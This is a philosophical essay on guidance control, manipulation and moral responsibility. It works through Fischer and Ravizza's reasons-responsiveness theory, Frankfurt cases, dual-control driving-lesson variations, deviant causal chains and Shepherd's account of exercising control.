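Suppose a surgeon secretly implants a new mechanism of deliberation in a man while he sleeps. The mechanism responds well to reasons, and the next morning it leads him to sell his house. Fischer and Ravizza hold that he lacks guidance control of the sale because the mechanism is not his own. To make a mechanism her own, a person has to take responsibility for it, which most people do gradually as they grow up. Fischer lists three conditions for taking responsibility. She must see herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices affect the world. She must accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment because of how she makes those choices. And her view of herself must be based on the evidence in an appropriate way.

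Ownership therefore depends on history as well as on how the agent would behave now. Fischer and Ravizza support this with cases of drunkenness. Two drunk people may be equally out of control, while only the one who chose to get drunk is responsible for what he does. In their reply to Michael Bratman, they concede that such cases don't settle the matter, because history might count only when someone currently fails to respond to reasons. But they think it would be odd if history mattered only then.

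Bratman imagines a surgeon who operates on him without his knowledge and leaves him with harmonious desires that respond strongly to reasons. He agrees that she has behaved badly, but says it doesn't follow that she has failed to create a responsible agent. A related worry is that a surgeon could also implant the beliefs by which people take responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza would say that implanted beliefs are not based on the evidence in the appropriate way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it is really impossible to induce an appropriate basis artificially too.

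Fischer thinks an agent can have the history that responsibility requires even if someone else partly designed him. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* reports his view of two cases involving a man called Plum. When somebody manipulates Plum directly and immediately, Fischer says that Plum is not responsible, because he does not own the mechanism. When the designer interferes only at the beginning of Plum's life, Fischer allows that Plum can be responsible, because he then has time to take responsibility for how he deliberates.

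The condition about resentment seems out of place in an account of control rather than responsibility. Mele describes a philosopher, Phil, who is convinced that moral responsibility is only a useful myth. Phil does not consider himself a fair target for resentment, so according to the original theory he does not have guidance control of anything he does. But he can surely still drive a car. Fischer is willing to drop this condition and keep the other two. The condition about making a difference is more relevant to control, since a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken has no reason to steer with it.

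Ownership also matters to control because it helps to determine *whose* control it is. If Black's computer had made Jones vote for Reagan, the vote would have been responsive to Black's aims. Fischer and Ravizza compare a person manipulated in this way to a marionette, which someone else controls.

### A chip against weakness of will

Ovenden, another critic of the theory, argues that a person can act intentionally through a responsive mechanism she has taken responsibility for, and still not guide her action. The counterexample involves an anti-akrasia chip (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement).

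Suppose Rosa often judges that she should stop after one glass of wine, and then has three. She has a surgeon fit a chip that detects what she judges best and, whenever her will is about to fail, makes her act on that judgement. She understands the chip, wanted it, and regards what it makes her do as her own doing. Tonight she judges that she should stop but begins to waver, and the chip makes her put down the glass. The whole process responds to reasons. If there had been a good reason to accept another glass, such as a toast at her sister's wedding, Rosa would have judged differently and the chip would have followed her judgement. Even so, it may seem that the chip, rather than Rosa, guided her hand.

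The argument assumes that having guidance control of an action means actually guiding it. Fischer and Ravizza could reject this and say that "guidance control" is their name for the control that responsibility requires. Rosa probably deserves some credit for a sober evening, since she chose the chip for this purpose. They would find it harder to deny that she owns the mechanism, because she seems to have met all their conditions for ownership.

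Rosa also probably has some control over her drinking. Whether she has a second glass depends on her judgement because she arranged for it to. She resembles Pettit's traveller, who gives a friend his passport to stop himself from flying off on impulse. She does lack control through her own effort at the moment when she puts down the glass. The example therefore suggests that a person can control whether something happens without guiding the movement that brings it about, but not that influence without any responsiveness could be control.

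### The agent, the mechanism or the causes

We could more simply describe the agent, rather than a mechanism, as responsive to reasons. McKenna later defended a theory of this sort. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo but would gladly pick up his guitar if Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to, so Frank is responsive to reasons. Describing the agent this way matches how people ordinarily talk and avoids having to say when two mechanisms are the same.

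Hu defends an agent-based view on which, very roughly, an agent is responsive to reasons if she would do otherwise given sufficient reason to. This improves on an older idea that a person acts freely if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. An addict can count as free on the older view because he would have refused the drug if he had not wanted it, but he is not responsive on Hu's view if no reason would have led him to refuse.

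Agent-based views have difficulty with Frankfurt-style examples. If a demon stands ready to make Frank go on playing the banjo, Frank will not respond to Hendrix's request, even though the demon never has to do anything. We can get the right answer by asking what Frank would do if the demon were absent. But this amounts to setting aside everything except the features of Frank that actually produce his playing, which Fischer calls the mechanism.

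A time-travel story by Yishai Cohen raises a similar problem for mechanisms. People in the story can kill by willing someone's death, and the victim can survive by willing to nullify the attempt. Zoe travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self, who nullifies the attempt. There is no possible scenario in which young Zoe lets herself die, because then there would be no older Zoe to attack her. So her mechanism seems unresponsive to reasons. But if the attacker is instead an unrelated time traveller called Amy, young Zoe's mechanism is responsive, although nothing inside her is different. Cyr and Tognazzini reject Cohen's conclusion that time travel would refute Fischer and Ravizza. Still, his story makes it harder to identify a capacity with a list of facts about what would have happened.

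Carolina Sartorio's theory drops both mechanisms and unrealised possibilities. She holds that whether an act is free depends only on its actual causes. As Hu presents her argument, what the agent would have done in other circumstances is not part of the act's history, so it cannot help make the agent free. Sartorio claims that the actual causes are richer than people usually think, because they include the *absence* of reasons. Frank plays the banjo partly because Hendrix has not asked him to stop. A compulsive banjo player's behaviour would not have that cause, since he would have ignored the request.

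This account relies on contested claims about causation. Sartorio holds that absences can be causes and that causes make a difference, but in a weaker sense than the usual counterfactual one, according to a review of her book *Causation and Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She needs the weaker sense for cases like the demon's. With the demon present, Frank would have played the banjo even if Hendrix had asked him not to, so his playing does not counterfactually depend on the absence of the request.

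*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* offers a reply that keeps a role for unrealised possibilities. It uses David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. What someone would have done can provide such information. For example, learning that a driver on an empty road would have braked for a child tells us that she was watching the road and that what she saw was guiding her foot. Sartorio could agree and still say that the watching is what matters. On either view, the driver's actual behaviour was a response to how things were.

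### Why haphazard acts fail

Consider again the driver who brakes without watching the traffic. We hold that process fixed and change the reasons. We put a child on the crossing, or a lorry so close behind her that braking would be dangerous. She doesn't look, so she presses the pedal exactly as she would have done otherwise. If B is her pressing the brake at a given moment, then

P(B if there is sufficient reason to brake) = P(B if there is sufficient reason not to brake).

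Better brakes would give her more influence over the car's speed, but the two probabilities would remain equal.

She is not strongly responsive, since she will sometimes brake when there is sufficient reason not to. Sometimes she will happen to keep her foot off the pedal when a lorry is close behind, and so do what the reasons require, but she still fails the weak test because she doesn't recognise the reason. The driver who taps the brake in time with a song can pass it. Suppose he sees the lorry in his mirror, understands that he shouldn't brake, and doesn't brake, but only because the song has reached a pause. He meets the short definition of weak responsiveness, which requires only that there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, that he recognised it, and that he did otherwise.

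Todd and Tognazzini's definition of reactivity excludes him, because it requires the agent to do otherwise *for that reason*. He kept his foot up because of the song and would have pressed if there had been a beat. So he is not even weakly reactive, and therefore not moderately responsive, however good he is at recognising reasons. Fischer makes the related point about freedom that the mere possibility of something different happening, perhaps by accident or through a random process, is not an ability to do otherwise.

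Taking responsibility for the tapping would not give the driver control, since a mechanism can be his own without responding to anything on the road. He might seem to have more control on an agent-based theory, because he might stop tapping and brake hard if a child ran out. If he would, he responds to children and has some control over whether he hits one. But he still has no control over his speed on a clear road if neither the traffic nor his own wishes affect the taps. If he would keep tapping even with a child in front of him, he is no more responsive than the mechanism.

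For Sartorio, whether the driver is responding to reasons depends on what caused each tap. A careful driver leaves the brake alone partly because there is no child on the crossing. The tapping driver presses the brake because of the beat, and neither the presence nor the absence of a child is among the causes.

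## The car with dual controls

Fischer and Ravizza use a driving lesson to argue that a person can control what a car does even when she could not have made it do anything else. A learner called Sally wants to turn right, and she steers the car round the corner. The instructor has a second set of controls and would have steered the car right if Sally had tried to go any other way. She doesn't try, so he does nothing.

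Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, makes himself the driver. In his main version, the steering is secretly broken, so that if he tried to turn another way, the car would veer right exactly as it actually does. The instructor appears in a note, because Fischer thinks it makes no difference whether the backup is a person or a mechanical fault. The instructor needs his own steering wheel, because with only a brake he could stop Sally from going left but could not make the car go right. In the United States, the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, confirmed in a letter that its standards did not forbid dual steering controls for driver training.

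In an ordinary car, Sally could have decided to turn left, and the car would have gone left, so she would have had both regulative control and guidance control. In the driving-school car she guides the turn in the same way, so she has guidance control, but she lacks regulative control. Fischer marks this difference by saying that Sally *controls* the car but does not have control *over* it. Ordinary speakers don't use the phrases this way, so the technical terms are safer.

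### Frankfurt's cases

The example has the same structure as the story of Jones, who votes for Reagan on his own initiative while Black's computer is set to intervene if needed. Frankfurt devised such cases to attack the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which people are morally responsible only for acts that they could have avoided. If determinism means that nobody could have done otherwise, the principle implies that nobody is responsible for anything. Fischer noted in 1982 that both sides of the free-will debate usually accepted the principle and argued about whether determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise.

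Black's computer plays no part in what Jones does, so Frankfurt holds that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without it. If so, the principle is false. Frankfurt's replacement principle excuses a person who acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise. It does not excuse Jones, whose reasons for his vote had nothing to do with Black.

Sally's situation differs from Jones's because Black would have changed what Jones decided, while the instructor would have changed only where the car went. Sally could still have decided to go left and turned her own wheel left. So she has regulative control over her hands and lacks it only over the car's direction.

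Peter van Inwagen defended a version of the principle by distinguishing between a particular event and a general fact. If events with different causes are always different events, a right turn produced by the instructor would have been a different turn from the one Sally made. So she could have prevented her own turn, though she could not have prevented the car from going right. Fischer replied that control requires an alternative in which the agent does something else because of her own practical reasoning. If Sally had steered left and the car had still gone right, a different event would have happened, but she would not have done what she set out to do.

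This reply extends the thesis's requirement for actual influence to alternatives. Suppose a loose joint in the steering might have made the car lurch left, whatever Sally did with the wheel. The car could then have gone left, but the loose joint would not have given Sally any power to guide it left.

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, says the same of smaller alternatives, such as a blush that would have warned Black that Jones was about to decide the other way. He compares getting responsibility out of an involuntary blush to alchemy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), the debate over Frankfurt's cases is still open, and some philosophers say Jones was able to do otherwise, because Black was ready to block his ability but did not remove it.

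### Influence when there is a backup

Sally's turn is a problem for the claim that control requires influence. If she had steered left, the car would still have gone right, so by the plain counterfactual test she made no difference to whether it went right. In Fischer's version with the broken steering, she made no difference to exactly how the car turned either, because it would have followed the same path.

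Fischer's account of how people control the consequences of their movements suggests a solution. It has two stages:

1. The mechanism that produces the bodily movement must be moderately responsive to reasons.
2. The consequence must be sensitive to the movement. There must be some other movement the agent could have had reason to make, such that the consequence would not have followed if she had made it. In testing this, we keep the type of process that actually led from her movement to the consequence, and we assume that no new event steps in to produce the same consequence.

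Fischer calls an event that would intervene like this, such as the instructor seizing the wheel, a triggering event. If we leave it out and let the steering work as usual, the car goes left when Sally turns her wheel left, and she passes the test. We can therefore keep the claim that control requires influence, provided that we measure her influence through the process that actually moved the car and ignore backups that did nothing. Fischer admits that he has no theory of when two processes are of the same type, but this matters little for a car because a pedal is either connected to the brakes or not.

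The instructor also has a kind of control over the turn, because he could have sent the car left if he had wanted to. Frankfurt makes a similar point about Black in a passage reprinted in *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression*, where he says that whatever Jones is initially inclined to do, "Black will have his way." So Sally guides the turn, but the instructor could overrule her.

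### Control without touching the pedals

Suppose now that the instructor has a second brake and accelerator but no steering wheel. Fischer and Ravizza don't discuss this car. The five cases below, each with a different person in the second seat, are variations on their example.

The first is a watchful instructor. He watches the road with his foot above the brake, and he would press it if Sally missed a hazard. She drives well, so he never does. Sally controls the turn and chooses the route, but the instructor also seems to have some control over whether the car hits anything.

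Frankfurt explained how this is possible in a later paper, "The Problem of Action" (1978), with an example that Di Nucci quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013). A car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. Its driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never adjusts them. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

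The example rests on a general account of purposive behaviour, according to which the behaviour's course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. If a gust pushes the car out of its lane and the driver steers back, the gust explains the drift but not the correction. If a single swirling wind blew the car out of its lane and back again, nobody would have guided it back.

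Di Nucci concludes that guidance is a passive form of control, which a person can have without actively controlling anything. He wants such a notion because he hopes to explain what an action is by saying that the agent controls it, and this explanation would be circular if controlling were always a further action.

The watchful instructor has influence over the car, even though the journey would have gone the same without him. Influence depends on whether the outcome would differ across the things a person could do, and the car would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. He leaves the pedal alone because the road is clear. Fischer applies his two stages to omissions as well as actions, and this omission passes both because the instructor would have pressed the pedal if there had been good reason to, and the car would have responded.

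Pettit's rider, who lets his horse go where it likes but could turn it at any time, also holds control in reserve. Unlike Frankfurt's coasting driver, he has no particular course he would return the horse to if it strayed. The watchful instructor is like the driver when it comes to safety, because he wants to avoid a collision and is ready to prevent one. He is more like the rider when it comes to where the car stops, because he doesn't mind where Sally parks but could stop the car at the next lay-by if he wanted to. He has neither sort of control over whether she goes left or right at a junction, unless she does what he tells her.

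The instructor's readiness to brake does not reduce Sally's control of her driving. In an example Fischer discusses, the philosopher Keith Wyma recalls learning to ride a bicycle at four. His father ran beside him with his arms around him, ready to tighten his grip, and Wyma later wondered whether the ride had really been his own. He concludes that it was, because he could have faltered enough to need steadying but didn't. Fischer denies that responsibility requires this kind of leeway. He thinks it is enough that the boy guided the bicycle.

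Sally and the watchful instructor may even guide the car together. Mattei, who writes about shared action, holds that joint guidance consists in representing a task as shared and having a sense of being jointly committed to it. A learner and an instructor who both mean to get the car home in one piece could easily satisfy this. (So, perhaps, could a person who supervises an automated car, if the car can be committed to anything.)

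### Pressing the pedals without control

A haphazard instructor reads messages on his phone and occasionally presses the brake or the accelerator, without regard to the road or to Sally. The car slows down and speeds up as he presses, so he passes the second of Fischer's stages. He fails the first because he would press the same way whatever was on the road. He therefore doesn't control how smoothly the car turns or whether it hits anything, and he has no say in the route.

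The haphazard instructor intervenes constantly and the watchful one never does, so counting interventions is a poor way to find out who is in control. It is better to ask what each would have done if a child had stepped into the road. This fits William Powers's perceptual control theory, a psychological theory in which controlling something means bringing it to a predetermined state and keeping it there against disturbances, which is more than influencing or causing it (Powers, 2007). The haphazard instructor isn't trying to maintain any speed, and his presses are among the disturbances that Sally has to deal with.

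Now suppose a passenger is in the instructor's seat, and his foot slips onto the brake as he reaches for his bag. Unlike the haphazard instructor, the passenger doesn't even control his own foot, because Kelley requires a controlled movement to have an aim and the slip has none.

Suppose also that the sudden stop saves a cyclist whom neither Sally nor the passenger had seen. The slip would have happened even if the cyclist hadn't been there. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, describe a common idea in the philosophy of action, that if someone controls an outcome, it isn't an accident. This would explain why the cyclist should feel lucky but need not feel grateful to the passenger. Sally didn't control the stop either, though she would have braked if she had seen the cyclist.

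The next instructor is conscientious, but he doesn't know that his brake pedal has come loose from its cable. He would press it at the right moment. If no hazard appears, he and Sally will have the same experience as if the pedal worked. But he can't control the car's safety with the pedal, because pressing it can't slow the car. Frankfurt's coasting driver was prepared to intervene and able to do it effectively, whereas this instructor is only prepared. He fails Fischer's second stage, even though his foot would respond well to the road.

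Fischer discusses a similar case by Alison McIntyre. A forest ranger decides not to light a backfire against an approaching fire, unaware that her fuel tank has leaked dry and her matches are wet. Fischer and McIntyre agree that she is not responsible for failing to stop the fire, since she would have failed even if she had tried. She could still be to blame for not trying. The same would be true of the instructor if he saw a child in the road and, out of spite, left the useless pedal alone.

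The broken steering in Fischer's example doesn't deprive the driver of control in the way the loose brake pedal does, because the steering works properly for the turn he actually makes. The fault would matter only if he tried to turn elsewhere. The loose pedal has no working connection to the brakes.

The last instructor wants Sally to fail her test. He accelerates whenever she brakes and brakes whenever she accelerates, and his pedals are stronger than hers. He responds very closely to what she does, to suit his own aim, so he controls whether the car's speed is what she wants. He ignores the danger to other people, which makes his use of control worse but doesn't mean he lacks it. Sally still steers and can choose which way to turn, but he can keep her from getting where she wants to go.

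Sally's influence over her speed is now regular but backwards, like the father's influence over his contrary son in Pettit's example. If she notices the pattern, she can use it as the father could, by pressing the accelerator when she wants to slow down.

### Control that nobody has

The instructor who opposes Sally gains the control she loses, whereas the haphazard instructor reduces her control without gaining any. Suppose that she sees a red light, decides to stop at the line and presses the brake. At that moment the haphazard instructor happens to press the accelerator, and the car rolls into the junction. Her decision and her foot were as responsive to reasons as ever, but the connection between her foot and the car has become unreliable.

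We can describe Sally's loss of control with Shepherd's success rates. Perhaps she would stop within a metre of the line in 95 of 100 suitable circumstances if she were alone, but in only 60 with the haphazard instructor beside her. Nobody else has become better at stopping the car at the line, because the instructor's wishes about where it stops, if he has any, do not affect when he presses. So one person can lose control without anyone else gaining it.

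How much control Sally loses depends on what she is trying to control. She can still turn right and, unless the instructor stops the car altogether, choose the route. It also depends on how well she can compensate. In Powers's theory, a control system adjusts its action to cancel most of a disturbance. If the instructor taps the brake gently, Sally can do this by pressing her accelerator a little harder, but she can't if he brakes suddenly as she reaches a junction. If she knows about his habit, she can drive very slowly and leave a long gap in front. She may then have good control over whether she hits anything, though she still can't choose exactly where to stop.

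Suppose the haphazard instructor happens to leave the pedals alone during one turn. Fischer's test excludes interventions that did not happen, so it implies that Sally guided this turn as fully as any driver could. But Shepherd's measure includes the circumstances in which the instructor would have pressed a pedal, so it implies that she *had* less control over the turn than she would have had alone. I think both are right, because she exercised her control successfully at a time when it was easy to disrupt.

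Control can be lost in this way even when nobody is careless. Suppose Sally swerves round a fallen branch while the watchful instructor brakes for it. Either response would have been fine alone, but together they send the car into a skid. Sally and the instructor are each responding to a good reason, but for a moment neither controls the car.

### Having control and using it badly

One might object that the haphazard instructor controls the car but uses his control badly. He has a working brake and good eyesight. If he put his phone away, he could stop for a child as well as anybody.

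The objection is right about the control he *has*. To measure it in Shepherd's way, we suppose that he intends to stop for hazards and count how often he would succeed. He might do as well as the watchful instructor. (An instructor who couldn't see the road would do much worse.) But his actual presses don't *exercise* this control, because no intention about the car guides them. Similarly, a pianist who leans on the keyboard while reaching for a lamp has the ability to play, but she isn't using it.

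An instructor who brakes sharply to punish Sally for every small mistake has control but uses it badly, because he brakes for a bad reason. He intends to brake when she makes a mistake and to jolt the car, and he does both.

The thesis is therefore consistent with the haphazard instructor having control, because his influence *would* respond to his aims and to the road if he tried to drive properly. His haphazard presses add nothing to that control, and he would have just as much if he had never touched the pedals.

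This control is also less useful to Sally than the watchful instructor's. If a child stepped out now, the watchful instructor would brake, but the haphazard one would first have to look up from his phone, and the child would not cause him to look up. If the car then hit the child, we would blame the haphazard instructor more than one whose pedal had come loose without his knowledge, because the haphazard instructor could have prevented the collision by paying attention.

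## Results that match the aim by accident

A person's wish can cause exactly what he wants even though he doesn't control the result. The standard example comes from a 1973 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. Davidson adds that the climber may never have chosen to let go.

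Davidson held that an action is something that the agent's beliefs and desires both cause and make sense of. The climber's belief and desire caused him to let go and make sense of his letting go, yet he did not let go intentionally. The belief and desire must therefore also cause the action "in the right way", which they fail to do in cases of deviant causation like this one.

The climber is a harder case than the careless braker, because what he wanted affected what happened. Suppose he had a one in five chance of dropping the man if he wanted to be rid of him, and a one in a thousand chance if he didn't. His wish then made the result much more likely, so he passes the probabilistic test drawn from Pettit's account. The careless braker fails it because her wishes make no difference to when she brakes.

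The climber does worse on a test of reason-responsiveness. Suppose rescuers were a minute away, giving him an excellent reason to hold on. He might have acted on that reason if he had been deliberating. But Fischer and Ravizza would hold fixed the process that actually opened his hands. That process was fear, and it would have opened them whether or not rescuers were coming.

This doesn't explain every deviant case, because the deviation can come after the bodily movement. In another of Davidson's examples, Jones shoots at a man he wants to kill and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. Jones may have deliberated carefully and pulled the trigger exactly as he meant to, but his control over the shot did not give him control over the man's death.

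We could require the result to come about as the agent planned. Jones planned to kill with a bullet, so he would fail this test. But the climber knew that he could get rid of the man by loosening his hold, and that is how it happened, so he would pass. Plans also leave most things open. Shepherd mentions a golfer who aims for the middle of the fairway and gets there off a tree, and her plan may not have covered trees at all.

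### Dependence on the details

Christopher Peacocke proposed a different repair in his 1979 book *Holistic Explanation*. He requires the details of what happens to depend on the details of what the agent intends. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) formulates this as a one-to-one function, *m* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is what the agent intends and *m* is what she does. Any difference in *i* would have made a difference to *m*. A driver who turns the wheel 10 degrees because she intends to would have turned it 12 degrees if she had intended that instead.

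The climber fails this test. If he had intended to let go slowly, or with his left hand first, his hands would have slipped the same way. His fear depended on his wanting to let go, but not on how he wanted to do it.

But a one-to-one function is not sufficient. Suppose that faulty steering turns a car by 20 − *i* degrees whenever the driver intends a turn of *i* degrees. Different intended turns then produce different actual turns, but the actual turn matches the intended one only when she intends exactly 10 degrees. If she intends 10, she gets what she wanted by luck. John Bishop's version of the condition avoids this problem by requiring that, over a wide enough range of different intentions, the behaviour would have differed *correspondingly*.

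Peacocke's condition is also too strict, as Erasmus Mayr argues with an example from Scott Sehon. A baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. He would probably have moved it at the same speed if he had aimed for 69 or 71, because nobody can control their arm that precisely. Yet he surely moved it intentionally fast. The natural response is to require only that ranges of intention correspond to ranges of behaviour.

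Mayr replies with an example of two men whose ears wiggle. The first can choose whether to wiggle his ears, but not how they wiggle. The second cannot wiggle his ears, but on this occasion his intention to do so makes them wiggle by some deviant route. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and nothing else about the movement depends on what the man intends. So the movement's dependence on the details of the intention cannot explain why only the first man is in control. Shepherd answers that the first man could wiggle his ears again.

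### Success that the agent could repeat

Repeatability is central to Shepherd's own account, which measures the control an agent *has* by her success rate, as with Bill's darts. In his later book he defines *exercising* control more exactly. By an agent's plan he means whatever mental state sets out her goal and means, usually an intention. She exercises control to degree D on a particular occasion if and only if:

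1. Her behaviour matches her plan, or the relevant part of it, to degree D.
2. Her behaviour is within a sufficiently normal range for her across a comprehensive set of circumstances.
3. Her behaviour comes about by a causal route that, when taken, leads often enough to a match of degree D across that set.
4. Her plan is among the causes of her behaviour.

The third condition is the main one that excludes deviant cases. It requires P(match of degree D, given this route) to be high enough. Trembling hands seldom do what their owner intends, and frightened pigs seldom trample the person a gunman has just missed, so the climber and Jones both fail this condition.

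As with Nic's free throws, the answer depends on which circumstances we include. Shepherd imagines Tormund as anxious but well rested. Tormund usually does badly when he is this anxious and well when he is this rested, so we could make his success look deviant or normal by choosing which fact to hold fixed. Shepherd's solution is to use a comprehensive set of circumstances, which he builds by starting from the actual occasion, holding fixed both facts and anything else about Tormund that matters, and varying the rest as it might really have varied.

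He then tests the account on three sorts of success, of which *easy* success is the most relevant to random influence. An angel balanced on the head of a pin intends to fall. Its intentions produce completely random movements, but any movement will make it fall, so it always succeeds. Shepherd accepts that the fall is not deviant, since every available route leads to it. The case only appears to show random influence amounting to control. Like the woman who waved her arms at random to cause a traffic jam, the angel controls whether the outcome happens, as long as it would have stayed put if it had not intended to fall. It has no control over which way it falls.

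Rare success is a harder case for Shepherd. Suppose an agent succeeds only 4 per cent of the time. If her successes come about by a different route from her failures, we can assess that route separately. If the route is the same, Shepherd says that neither her successes nor her failures are deviant, and that the successes are partly luck. He may not be able to say this, because 4 per cent hardly seems "often enough" for the third condition.

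A basketball player called Dwight makes half of his free throws, and we can suppose that the way he shoots doesn't differ in any relevant respect between the shots that go in and the ones that miss. In his earlier paper, Shepherd holds that Dwight exercises no more control when he scores than when he misses, because the difference is only noise. The same should be true of the agent who succeeds 4 per cent of the time. She controls how good a chance she gives herself, and she controls this equally well whether she succeeds or fails.

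In Shepherd's case of *strange* success, Kawhi's shots bounce several times on the rim but usually go in. Shepherd sees nothing deviant here, provided that the bounces are a dependable way of scoring in those circumstances. This seems right, since a learner driver may hold the wheel badly and still put the car where she wants it.

But a dependable route can also be the wrong one. Suppose that whenever the climber wants to drop somebody, his hands shake and he drops them. Trembling is now a reliable way for him to get what he wants, and Shepherd's conditions no longer clearly exclude it. Kelley similarly holds that Davidson's original climber has a small degree of control over the drop, because he would have become nervous and dropped his partner in a range of similar circumstances. But he may have too little control for the drop to count as an action.

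Peacocke's condition still excludes the reliably nervous climber, because how he lets go does not depend on how he wants to let go. He also still does not respond to reasons, since he would drop the man even if he had decided that he ought to hold on. The second failing seems more serious. A climber who can only open his hands all at once may control whether he lets go, but he does not control this if his hands open before he has made up his mind.

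Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* that philosophers do not need a general criterion of deviance. They may not need one to judge whether the climber acted intentionally, since most people can tell without it. A criterion would be more useful for deciding who is in control when another person is involved, because people's intuitions about those cases conflict.

### When somebody else completes the act

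Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that the patient's body does exactly what she intends. Every detail of her movement depends on her intention, and she could succeed again and again. But Peacocke denied that the movement was her intentional action, because he thought agents must originate their own actions. He therefore added the condition that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

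*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* criticises this ban as arbitrary, using an example of Bishop's. An assistant does the job of a piece of nerve by holding together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. He does this intentionally, so his intentions are part of the causal chain, but it is hard to deny that the patient moves her own arm.

Bishop tried to explain the difference by feedback. When people move, they usually receive information about how the movement is going and adjust it. The assistant's patient still receives this information, but in the other case it goes to the neurophysiologist, if to anyone. However, *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* points out that the neurophysiologist could pass the information back to his patient, and the case would seem no less deviant.

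Bishop also gives a better explanation, which is that the neurophysiologist alone decides how the patient's body moves. He could raise her left arm when she means to raise her right. The assistant could stop her from moving by letting go of the wires, but could not make her move differently. The difference is like that between a driving instructor who has a steering wheel and one who has only a brake.

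Bishop thinks that what happens remains up to the neurophysiologist even if he adopts a general policy of matching the agent's intentions. That may be right about whether she performs a basic action, one that she does without doing anything else first, but it is too strict for control over results. Suppose a paralysed woman is reading a novel and nods whenever she wants her nurse to turn the page. The nurse decides to turn each page, and could refuse, but the reader controls how fast she reads. If the nurse starts skipping chapters that he thinks would upset her, he takes over some of that control, even if he means it kindly.

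We can tell the two situations apart by changing one person's wishes at a time. If the reader had wanted to stay on the page, would the nurse have left it alone? And if the nurse had been bored with the book, would he have turned it anyway? Help preserves my control to the extent that what the helper does follows my aims and not his own aims for the result. (He will have other aims, such as keeping his job, and these may be why he can be relied on.)

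Kelley describes a case in which you intend to kick your leg, and a doctor who can read minds decides to fulfil your intention by tapping your knee. Kelley says the doctor controls the kick and you do not. If you had known what he would do and had intended to kick by means of his tap, you would both have controlled the kick, in different ways and to different degrees. The reader uses her nurse as a means in this sense, but the patient with the wires needn't know that her assistant exists. Knowledge seems to matter more when the helper has to make a decision than when he only keeps a connection working.

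Other people can also interfere earlier, while somebody is still deciding what to do. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a person whom others manipulate directly at this stage does not intentionally decide at all, and so does not make even an unfree decision. Buckareff is replying to Derk Pereboom, who describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he will decide to kill her. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first version and that there is no relevant difference between each version and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth either.

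Buckareff thinks that the first version does differ from an ordinary deterministic process, because another agent intervenes in the brain to guarantee the outcome, as in Peacocke's example. Plum intends to make up his mind, as Peacocke's patient intends to move. On Buckareff's account, an agent exercises agency only if she first forms an intention in response to reasons and then guides the process until she has carried it out. Plum forms such an intention, but the neuroscientists guide what follows.

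This is persuasive if the scientists steer Plum's thoughts from moment to moment, but less so if they press a button once and leave him to reason. Pereboom points out that news of a defeat for the home team can make people more selfish without destroying their agency. Buckareff replies that nobody is using that news to guarantee a particular decision. That is true, but it concerns what the scientists are trying to do, and Plum might reason in the same way whether a button or a football result had made him more selfish.

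The scientists do control what Plum decides, because they would have left the button alone if they had wanted White to live. But Plum may still control how he carries out the murder, just as Ingham's gullible autocrat still controlled policy when his adviser controlled what he believed about it.

Buckareff accepts some outside contributions. A prosthetic device that replaces damaged brain tissue could help Plum decide without taking the decision from him. Neuroscientists could do the same if they had pledged always to help him achieve his goals, whatever they themselves wanted, though they would share responsibility for the murder.

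In *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, Magill asks instead what the agent would have done without the intervention. If her own training and habits would not have led her to act on the desire, the intervener has cut her behaviour off from her character, and Magill calls the result "quasi-acting". If the intervener produces exactly what she would have done anyway, her character has its usual effect. This comparison is useful, but it can make an intervener look too harmless. A nurse who turns the pages of his patient's book to suit himself may happen to read at the same speed as she does, but she still cannot make him slow down.

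### Whether control is the absence of luck

Frankie's home run and the death of Jones's victim were both lucky from the agent's point of view, and Kelley says outright that luck is antithetical to control. So perhaps controlling a result just means getting it without luck. However, Jennifer Lackey argues in *What luck is not* (2008) that lack of control is neither necessary nor sufficient for luck.

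Lack of control isn't sufficient for luck, since nobody controls the sunrise, but it is not a matter of luck that the sun will rise tomorrow. Lackey's case of a demolition worker is meant to show that lack of control isn't necessary either. The worker presses a button to blow up a warehouse. A mouse has gnawed through the wires, but a colleague, unaware of this, has just hung his coat where the break is, and the metal hanger completes the circuit. The warehouse blows up as she intended. She seems to have controlled the explosion, yet it was extremely lucky that it happened.

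On Shepherd's account, whether she controlled the explosion depends on where we start. If we start when she presses the button, with the hanger in place, she would succeed almost every time. If we start before her colleague arrives, she would usually fail, because he could hang his coat anywhere. Shepherd's rule is to start from the actual occasion, which favours saying that she had control. Kelley's account also gives the worker a kind of control. A small change in where the coat went would have prevented the explosion, but the explosion did depend on her aim, since she would not have pressed the button if she had wanted the warehouse to stand.

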